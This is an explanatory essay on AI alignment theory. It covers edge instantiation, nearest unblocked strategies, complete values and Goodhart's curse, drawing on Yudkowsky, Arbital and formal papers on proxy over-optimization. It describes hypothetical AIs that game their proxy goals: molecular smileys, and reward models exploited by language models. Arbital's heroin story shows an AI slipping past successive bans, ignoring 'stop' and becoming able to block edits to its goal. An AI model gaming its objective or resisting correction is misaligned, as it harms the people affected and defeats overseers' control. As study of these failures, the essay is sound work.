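# Does a world-optimizing AI need complete values? Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies

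## What are edge instantiation, nearest unblocked strategies and complete values?

Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are two failures that some AI safety researchers expect from a powerful AI whose goal captures only part of what people want. In edge instantiation, the option that best meets the goal is an extreme case that nobody had in mind. In nearest unblocked strategy, people forbid a bad option and the AI switches to a very similar one that the ban does not cover. Both ideas belong to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and both owe most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Together they suggest that an AI acting on the whole world would need complete values, meaning a goal with nothing important left out.

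### The smile example

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made one of the early proposals for giving a very intelligent machine good goals. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes in them. He preferred to train simple machines first to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behavior had produced it.

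In his reply, Yudkowsky considered the simplest version of the proposal, a machine that learns from examples of smiling people and then produces as many smiles as it can. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

This case illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. An optimizer is a system that searches among options for one that scores high on some criterion, which here is smiles. Smiles are the machine's actual goal, but they are only a proxy for the happiness that people want. The machine's option space is the set of actions, plans or outcomes it can consider, and optimization pressure is how hard and how widely it searches that space. While the machine is weak, its option space holds few ways of getting a smile besides pleasing somebody, so pursuing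 the proxy also serves the real aim. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, the space also includes smiles with no person behind them, and the machine can make more of these from the available matter by making each one smaller. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, Yudkowsky stressed that the machine would make real people smile first, which would look to its builders like experimental confirmation that the method works.

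Hibbard had read a draft of the chapter and argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that its scenario contradicted itself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky gave two answers in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post. The first was that noticing a difference is easier than drawing the category where people want it. If the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits every label, and so does a rule that excludes them, because no molecular smiley was in the set. The labels therefore do not determine which rule the machine learns. The second answer was that even a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile could take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies.

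The second answer is the more serious objection. Hibbard was surely right that a very capable machine could tell a face from a drawing of one, and better training data might correct the category. But smiling is different from being happy, however accurately the machine recognizes smiles.

Hibbard's proposal was richer than the example that made it famous. He wanted machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His warning is a good example of the problem Yudkowsky was describing, and it came about fifteen years before the problem had its own entry.

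### The two terms and their history

Edge instantiation is the tendency for whatever scores highest on a goal to be an extreme case that the people who set the goal did not intend. The molecular smiley is technically a smile, but an extremely small one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, hypothesizes that for advanced AI the problem will matter in practice and will return after most simple attempts to fix it, though it may be solvable.

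When a strategy is forbidden, the nearest unblocked strategy is the most similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover. If engineers penalized molecular smileys, for example, the machine might next plan to make slightly larger plastic ones. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents this as a foreseeable result of any attempt to rule out bad behavior one penalty at a time.

The worry that getting exactly what you ask for can go badly is far older than computers, and appears in the story of King Midas and in stories about genies. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the subject, traces its application to AI back to at least 1947 and the story *With Folded Hands* (Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 12*). Yudkowsky also began with wishes, in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which dealt with what goes wrong when a wisher states only part of what matters. He followed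 it with *Value is Fragile* in January 2009, and presented the argument to academic AI researchers in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the wider problem perverse instantiation. An AI perversely instantiates its goal when it satisfies the goal's criteria in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". In one of his examples, also about smiles, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into a permanent beam. In Grace's summary, Bostrom answers objections like Hibbard's by saying that the AI may know perfectly well what its programmers meant. Knowing this gives it no reason to do what they meant, because its goal is to produce smiles.

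Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, finds Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation vague because it depends so heavily on the word "intention". Nobody who built the Go program AlphaGo intended move 37, which stunned the champion Lee Sedol, and people use such programs because they find what nobody had thought of. The criticism is fair, and the narrower term "edge instantiation" only partly answers it. Yudkowsky classes edge instantiation as a special case of perverse instantiation in which the bad answers lie at the extremes of the option space, but somebody still has to judge which extremes are bad. Move 37 was a welcome surprise because the rules of Go define winning completely, and winning was all that anyone wanted from the program.

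The fullest explanations of both terms come from Arbital, a website that its founders imagined as a successor to Wikipedia. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* says that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote its alignment pages in about 2015 to 2017. The page on edge instantiation was last edited on 12 March 2016. The project ended in 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum, later moved the pages to its own site.

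### Orthogonality and complexity of value

Yudkowsky names two premises on which the problem of edge instantiation depends.

One premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not by itself bring good goals. An AI of almost any ability could in principle pursue almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. The smile machine would therefore care about what people meant only if somebody had built it to care. Without this premise, the machine would be much less alarming, because it would come to see what mattered as it grew more capable, and would act on it.

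The other premise is complexity of value, which holds that human values have no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value* frames this in terms of algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If human values fit into a few lines of code, people could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring option would then be the best one, however strange it looked.

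The main support for the premise is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Attempts to reduce the list to one item tend to fail once an optimizer has more options. A system that maximizes happiness but can make only small changes might well give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. A powerful system has more effective methods that don't require freedom, such as creating a great number of brains set to maximum happiness.

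Arbital adds a counting argument. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. Fewer than one in 10^24 strings of that length can be compressed to 990 bytes, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits and 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24. So the claim that human values reduce to one elegant principle starts out very unlikely. This is only a presumption, because human values were produced by evolution and culture, not drawn at random from all possible strings. Arbital allows that a short program might pick them out by rerunning whole evolutionary histories, but sets that possibility aside because the program would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings.

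Fragility of value is a separate proposition that often appears alongside complexity and is easily confused with it. It is the claim that leaving out a small part of our values could lose most or all of the value. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than the 95 percent one would naively expect, if the missing 50 bytes were the ones that require a conscious being to be there to experience the good life. Somebody could accept that values are complex but doubt that they are fragile. The case for complete values depends much more on fragility, because if values were not fragile, a goal with a few gaps would lose only a little.

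### A full list and a pointer

An AI has complete values if its goal includes everything people care about, or would care about on reflection. Arbital calls this "full coverage". If such an AI were ordered to make people safe, it would not drive human freedom toward zero, because the loss of freedom would lower its score. A goal that included freedom but gave it far too little weight would still be complete in this sense, though it would be wrong in a different way.

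Designers could aim for complete values by trying to write or train the whole list into the AI, or by giving it a pointer, which is a goal that refers to whatever people value and leaves the AI to find out what that is. The pointer may be short even if the list is enormously long. Arbital therefore limits its claim about complexity of value to solutions that are not "meta", its word for goals with this extra step of finding out. Its examples of meta solutions include an AI that notices ambiguities and asks about them, and coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

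If completeness required a finished list of values, the length of the list alone would make the project look hopeless. With a pointer, the hard part is defining "value", because the AI needs a correct rule for inferring what people care about from what they say and do. Arbital lists the search for a simple rule of this kind as unsolved.

### Sovereigns, genies and the two claims

How much an AI must know about human values may also depend on its job. *Superintelligence* distinguishes between two designs. A genie takes one broad order at a time, carries it out and then waits for another. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may pursue broad, very long-range objectives on its own authority.

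The genie is one form of task-limited system, an AI that carries out orders it can complete with bounded effort and then stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) gives reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe. Its users can answer questions before and during the work. An adequate description of "cure cancer", one that rules out killing the patients and other side effects, may also be simpler than a description of everything that matters. The expected gain is modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" in the page's words, and a drawback is that whoever gives the orders is constantly tempted to misuse them.

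Neither label determines how hard a system searches. Grace, in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), points out that an AI which worked in an office and never tried to take over the world would still count as a sovereign. A modest order can also lead to extreme effort. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips can always spend more resources on becoming surer that there are ten. The question of complete values is sharpest for the world-optimizer, which acts on the world to raise its score as far as it can, with no set limit on scope or effort.

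Yudkowsky concludes that the builders of powerful AI must do at least one of the following: give it complete values, limit its optimization so that it does not push toward extremes, make it avoid large impacts, or find some other solution. This suggests two claims. The first is that unbounded optimization requires complete values, because a world-optimizer with an incomplete goal will ruin whatever the goal omits. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed, strong optimization tends to push the variables it ignores to extreme values. The second claim is that completeness is largely irrelevant without extreme search, so a system that never looks among the extreme options can work safely with a rough and partial goal. This does not follow from the first claim, and it goes further than Yudkowsky, who expects that even a successfully limited optimizer would leave its builders with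 a severe problem of ambiguity about what they had asked for.

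## Why does strong optimization end at extreme instances of a goal?

A strong optimizer can end at an extreme because its goal omits something or contains errors. If the goal omits something, the search uses up whatever was omitted to raise the score. If the goal is merely inaccurate, the search settles on the options that the goal overrates most. Omission and error often occur together, but they cause harm under different conditions, and a search can sometimes reach an extreme without harming anyone.

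### Omitted variables

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the Edge website, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

A strong optimizer can push a variable to an extreme when its score leaves that variable out. Nothing in the score keeps the variable at its usual level, so the optimizer will change it for even the smallest gain. A self-driving car scored only on arrival time would accept any amount of passenger discomfort to arrive one second sooner. A variable left out of the score may still stay where it is if changing it neither helps nor hinders the goal. The variables that go to extremes are usually those that use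 up something the goal needs, such as money, time or matter.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition for resources. It represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Human utility rises with every number on the list. A cost function also rises with every number, and because resources are limited, a state is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

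The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world continuously, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their results hold for any method of optimization.

Their Theorem 1 is close to Russell's remark. If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

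The paper acknowledges that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. How much is lost depends on how people value the attributes and how the attributes trade off against one another. In a small example that is not from the paper, four goods share 100 units, and the proxy is the total of the first two. The table shows the result under three possible versions of what people want as the optimizer moves units from the omitted goods to the counted ones.

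| Amounts of the four goods | Proxy | Utility as a sum of logarithms | Utility as a sum of square roots | Utility as a plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 40, 40 | 20 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 100 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 80 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 100 |
| 49, 49, 1, 1 | 98 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 100 |
| 49.99, 49.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 99.98 | −1.4 | 14.3 | 100 |

With logarithms, an extra unit of a good matters less the more of it there already is, and having almost none is terrible. The optimizer raises utility at first because the counted goods were scarce. After the even split it lowers utility, which falls without limit as the omitted goods approach zero. The damage comes late and quickly. The last step in the table adds less than two units to the proxy but lowers utility by 9.2 units, about ten times the gain up to the even split. With square roots, utility also falls,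 but never below 14.1. With a plain sum, utility doesn't fall, because a unit of one good fully makes up for a unit of another.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for the ruinous case. For every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If the world moves far enough in any direction, then, it becomes either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

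The proof shows why strong optimization in particular is dangerous. Compactness guarantees that one acceptable state has the highest proxy score of all the acceptable states. From that state, the robot can still raise the score by shifting a little from an attribute the proxy omits to one it counts. The new state can't be acceptable, because it scores higher than every acceptable state. A robot that stopped early might never reach such a state, but one that maximizes the proxy must end in an unacceptable state.

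The plain sum fails the condition when goods also trade at a constant rate. Moving a million units from one good to another then changes neither total resource use nor total utility, so the acceptable states have no bound. But the constraint matters as much as the utility. The paper's own example is a system that recommends content online and affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the plain sum of these four attributes, but the limit applies to the sum of their squares, so each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the others. With a proxy made of any two attributes, utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. If the squares are counted as the units, this example is the same as the square-root column of the table. The loss is limited because the omitted attributes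 stop at zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in utility per unit of resource spent on it. They show that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and that the amount of resource needed for an extra unit never approaches zero. Economists would recognize the shrinking sensitivity as diminishing returns or rising opportunity cost.

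Most of what people value seems to have diminishing returns. Few would give up the last of their freedom for any amount of extra knowledge. It is more doubtful that an omitted attribute can always fall far enough, and this probably varies a great deal from one value to another. Neglecting a preference about carpet color, for example, can do only limited harm. In this model, the dispute over whether values are fragile is about how bad the world becomes when one attribute reaches its minimum.

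An incomplete goal may produce excellent results at first, because a system that is still removing waste has no need to sacrifice anything. In the model, the starting state may lie well inside the limit, and the robot can then improve everything at once until the slack runs out. After that, it can make further gains only by taking from what the goal omits. A commenter on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model excludes gains in efficiency, such as when somebody who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason starts sleeping in a bed and is better off in every respect, or when two sides negotiate and avoid a war. This overstates the model's assumption, which rules out such gains only once the slack is gone.

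### Keeping the omitted attributes safe

The simplest remedy in the same model is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Its proxy is then true utility with those attributes held at their starting values. Under Proposition 2, any gain in such a proxy is an equal gain in utility, so over-optimization disappears. But much of the benefit may disappear too. Starting from 10, 10, 40 and 40 in the four-goods example, a robot that may not change the last two goods has only 20 units to work with, and these are already divided evenly, so it can do nothing useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that it would be hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

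Another remedy is to let the human revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which might destroy an enormous amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The human's best policy would be to switch such a robot off immediately (Proposition 3). The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which may take from an omitted attribute but does so without waste.

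With an efficient robot, the human can improve things by choosing a proxy made up of the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Theorem 3 guarantees that utility then rises with the proxy as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state. In the logarithmic version of the example, the starting sensitivities are 1/10 for the scarce goods and 1/40 for the plentiful ones, so the proxy should count the two scarce goods. This remains the right choice until all four goods reach 25.

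Proposition 4 extends this to a series of steps. At each step, the human looks at the new state, picks the attributes that have become most sensitive and issues a new proxy. Each step improves on the last if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, because the human then has no clear choice of which attributes to include in the proxy. This may happen before the world reaches the best possible state.

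Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine both remedies to reach the best state. At each step, the proxy contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others alone. In the four-goods example, the robot might start by trading the first good against the third, giving 25, 10, 25 and 40, and then trade the second against the fourth, giving 25 of each. Proposition 5 shows that this process converges on the human optimum if the utility function is concave (diminishing returns) and the cost function is convex (rising costs).

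These results are encouraging about incomplete proxies, but they depend on the human knowing the full list of values. To choose the right attributes at each step, the human has to know how much every attribute matters in the present state, including those the robot never hears about. The authors also note that the robot must keep accepting new instructions.

### Selecting for error

A search can go wrong even if its goal leaves nothing out. Suppose people estimate the value of many options, and their estimates are right on average but sometimes too high or too low. If they choose the option with the highest estimate, they have probably overestimated it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

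Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are really worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate for a good action will be about $12. Each bad action has a 37 percent chance of having a higher estimate than that, and since there are five of them, the probability that a bad action has the highest estimate overall is about 90 percent.

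On average, then, choosing the action with the highest estimate yields about −$17, compared with −$5 for choosing at random. With only one action of each kind, the bad one would have the higher estimate just 38 percent of the time. More options mean more chances for a large error, and the curse favors the options people know least about.

Several things can protect against this, including very precise estimates and errors that affect all the options equally. An analyst could also lower each estimate according to its uncertainty, so that an estimate of $100 for a wildly uncertain action would count for little. Arbital accepts this Bayesian remedy in principle but warns that it requires the right prior (the initial expectation) and an accurate sense of how uncertain each estimate is. If either is badly wrong for some options, a wide enough search will tend to find those options.

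Goodhart's law describes a similar failure in organizations. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which could only weaken the connection between lines of code and useful work. Yudkowsky combined the law with the optimizer's curse and named the result Goodhart's curse. If U is the proxy and V is what people truly value, a powerful search for high U will tend to select places where U is higher than V, because an unusually large value of U is unusually likely to be an overestimate. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile and doesn't know that V exists.

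A natural response is to have the AI treat its goal as an estimate and improve it as it learns. This is the pointer approach to complete values. Arbital distinguishes between the AI's current estimate, U, and the formal target, T. Learning brings U closer to T but does not reduce any difference between T and V. In the page's example, the programmers define human values by reference to the human brain. While the AI is still ignorant about brains, it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that T requires giving everybody heroin. Shouts of "stop" no longer give it any information, because it already knows everything it needed to learn to determine T. Its uncertainty had kept it from acting on the mistake in the definition, and it lost that protection as it learned.

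In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish a purely statistical effect, which they call regressional, from a worse one. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects for high noise, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests. No inexact measure can avoid this, but the selected options may still be much better than average.

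In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting strongly for a proxy pushes the world into states where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. This can happen because people learned an oversimplified rule. A straight line, for example, may fit the observed data well but be badly wrong far outside their range, where the terms it ignores become large. It can also happen because the world works differently in those states. For example, the usual relationship between altitude and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so even a perfect fit to measurements near the ground would give the wrong wind speed for a tall enough structure.

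The extremal variant of Goodhart's law is the closest match to edge instantiation, since molecular smiley faces lie outside the range of cases in which smiles go with happiness. With only a regressional error, Hibbard's machine would have produced people somewhat less happy than their smiles suggested, which would have been a much less serious failure.

### Light and heavy tails

Goodhart's curse does not always do damage, and Arbital leaves the exact conditions open. The page credits Scott Garrabrant with a case in which maximizing the proxy score is still the best policy. In this case, the true value and the score are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve). For example, if the score is the sum of the value and an independent error, each with mean 0 and variance 1, an option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5, and one that scores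 20 has an expected value of 10. On average, half of the score is error, but a higher score still means a higher expected value.

Whether this carries over to other distributions depends largely on their tails, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, so if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 meters, both are probably very tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If two strangers have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably has ordinary wealth.

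Strong optimization can also favor extreme error when a proxy score is the sum of true value and error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that in a normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of the results at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If value and error are both normally distributed, a high score is therefore more likely to come from some of each than from an extreme amount of either. With heavy-tailed distributions, a high score is more likely to come from an extreme amount of one. If the error has the heavier tail, the highest scores will consist almost entirely of error.

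In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of each result for the case where value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value approaches its level without selection as the selected scores get higher. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

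When error and value are independent, selecting for a high score never gives a lower expected value than choosing at random. Even in the "catastrophic" case, the expected value only falls back to that average. Independent error can therefore make strong optimization useless, but it cannot explain an outcome like the molecular smileys, which is far worse than doing nothing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace what happens on the way to the extreme. They consider a true goal that is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and vary the error:

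- With an exponentially distributed error, the expected goal rises and then reaches a plateau, so that further selection neither helps nor hurts.
- With an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, it rises and then drops sharply, back to the level of no selection at all.

Optimizing past the peak is harmful compared with stopping earlier. When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. If the goal does, the proxy tracks it almost perfectly at the extreme.

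For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a strict rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one should be no more selective than picking roughly the top half of the options. Picking the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only rough. In one of their examples with two power laws, trouble began only at about the top one in four million, while the rule would have predicted about one in 256.

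The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is the weakest part of these arguments, as several of the researchers acknowledge. In Arbital's example of ten actions, the errors are normally distributed and unbiased but far larger for the bad actions, so choosing the action with the highest estimate does worse than choosing at random. In their Theorem 6, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As selection becomes stronger, the expected value of the goal falls toward minus infinity.

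Light tails don't protect against this either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normally distributed and only mediocre options, those with a value between −1 and 1, have any error. Their error is also normally distributed, but with a larger spread, so the highest scores come almost entirely from overrated mediocre options. The paper gives zero as the limit of the true value under increasing selection. The limit should be 1, because selection favors the best of the mediocre options, but in either case the true value stops growing, however hard one selects.

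*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between error and goal more systematically. In the Gaussian case, it finds that the goal still grows without limit when the two are correlated, as long as the goal has the larger variance. This condition ensures that the proxy is positively correlated with the goal. In a joint normal distribution, the relationship between proxy and goal is the same straight line everywhere, so a proxy that is useful in ordinary cases is also useful at the extremes. Garrabrant's case is safe for the same reason, and it cannot represent the extremal variant, in which the relationship changes.

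In their other case, the error tends to be large where the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal toward zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A lighter tail is therefore not reliably safer when the error depends on the goal.

Leaving goods out of the proxy is an obvious source of such dependence. In the four-goods example with logarithmic utility, the proxy most overrates the states with almost nothing left of the omitted goods, which are also the worst states. The error is large because the proxy leaves out what makes these states bad. Searching for high scores therefore also selects for bad outcomes, so omitting a good can do much more damage than measuring every good with some noise.

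A wrong number can have the same effect as a missing variable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure represented the users' real preferences correctly but underestimated how strongly the habit would form. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the version scoring highest on a measure can do very badly on the true goal even when the two are well correlated overall.

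There is a little evidence about which kind of error real systems have. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings, while penalizing the language model for moving too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can defeat this penalty. The language model could very rarely give an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. This would barely change its overall behavior but could raise its average reward without limit, even though its answers would be no more useful than before.

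Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models to see whether this might happen. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. With the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 texts written by another language model. The rewards for these texts were roughly normal, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. A search for overrated sequences found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way, though it could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails have not prevented over-optimization in practice. Earlier experiments had found that pushing a reward model's score too far lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are not independent.

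Designers could rule out heavy-tailed errors by capping the reward, but a cap causes other errors where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI, nobody can measure the tail of the error or know in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

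Not knowing a tail's shape is no reason to think it is heavy, so the argument goes beyond the theorems on this point. But Maier and colleagues have a better reason to doubt that strong optimization is safe. The error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, and such an error is unlikely to be independent of the goal. Outside the Gaussian case, the theorems that make strong optimization look safe all assume that the error and the goal are independent.

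## Why does forbidding a bad option lead to a similar one?

When the option that scores highest under a goal is harmful, the quickest fix is to forbid that option without changing the goal. The goal then still gives high scores to the features that led the search to choose it, and very similar options usually share those features. If the ban doesn't cover one of these options, the search is likely to choose it next, and it may do just as much harm.

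If the forbidden option X scored far above everything unlike it, the AI will probably choose a similar option next, because even a slightly worse version of X still beats the rest. If something quite different scored almost as well as X, the AI may choose that instead, and it may be harmless.

### The heroin sequence

Arbital explains the mechanism with an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of people's brain states. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. As it understands the world better, its options expand to include giving people heroin, which is now the best one available under its goal. The programmers notice the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 points whenever the AI gives somebody heroin. The AI then settles on something acceptable, until its options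 expand again to include a new optimum that narrowly avoids the penalty. This cycle repeats several times.

| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the official list | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
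| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people choose to take it |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping with the garbage again and, much later, altering brains to make their own opiates |

Each of these patches works when the programmers first test it. A test can only show what the AI prefers among its current options, which do not yet include the next harmful one. The AI goes back to taking out the garbage whether the programmers have blocked every harmful option or missed one that it cannot carry out yet. In Arbital's story, the difference appears only after the AI has become capable enough to stop people from editing its goal.

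The penalty also has to be large enough. If the AI loses 100 points for giving somebody heroin, it will still do it if that raises the rest of its score by more than 100 points.

Arbital acknowledges that the outcome might be good if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, hid nothing from them and let them change its goal, but it advises against relying on this. It also warns that commercial incentives will make patches very attractive to developers who need to stop a current system's misbehavior immediately. It favors having an AI choose from a list of approved kinds of action over letting it choose any conceivable action that isn't on a list of banned ones. An approved list does not grow by itself when the AI becomes more capable.

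### Three preconditions

According to Arbital, this pattern should occur only under three conditions. One is that the system searches for options by their consequences, or by some other criterion that an option similar to X can also meet. A program that only follows a fixed list of steps won't look for another way to get the same result if someone deletes a step.

The domain must also be rich, meaning that the options around X are too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. A program barred from the center has eight other squares, and anyone can check that none of them is a near copy of the center, because the center lies on four winning lines, a corner on three, and an edge square on two. The ban therefore works as intended. Chemistry is rich, so someone who rules out heroin has probably missed another substance or trick with much the same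 effect.

The remaining condition is that the AI has no exact definition of what people value in the domain. Chess is too rich for anyone to list the good moves, but programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's goal, because the rules define a win exactly, as they do in Go. Arbital adds an exception for programs that play badly. An early chess program might keep wasting its queen on the right edge of the board because of a flaw in how it chose moves. If its programmers banned that move, the same flaw might make it waste the queen on the left edge instead.

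### How many bans would it take?

The number of bans needed depends heavily on how many ways the options can vary. Suppose, in an example that is not Arbital's, that the harmful options fill a region 60 units wide in every dimension, and that each ban covers a cell 10 units wide in every dimension. If the options vary in only one dimension, 6 bans cover them all. Two dimensions require 6 × 6 = 36 bans. Ten dimensions require 6^10, or about 60 million, so 1,000 bans would cover less than 0.002 percent of the harmful region.

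The same arithmetic shows how valuable broader bans can be. With cells 30 units wide, 1,024 bans would cover the ten-dimensional region. If the harm depended on only two of the ten dimensions, 36 bans that ignored the other eight would be enough, but people would have to know which two matter. Broad bans also tend to cover harmless options. In the heroin story, the programmers have to word one of their penalties carefully so that the AI doesn't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

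The illustration overstates the difficulty in one respect, because the bans only need to cover the parts of the region that score well and that the AI can reach. But the AI can reach more of the region as its abilities grow, so bans that are sufficient this year may not be next year.

### Learning the rule behind the bans

A sensible person doesn't need anything like 60 million prohibitions, and a machine that learns might not either. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered this possibility in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* (2017). In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they then add separate bans for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. It would be much better to give the robot the first few bans as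 examples and have it work out what they have in common. Armstrong points out that even the ban on white vases requires some learning, since the ban has to apply at any time, in any place and in any light.

One reader of the post argued that neural networks already tend to generalize in this way, because training favors relatively simple rules that fit the examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases only. Another reader replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits all the evidence may be that whatever gets the button pressed is good, which is not what they meant to teach.

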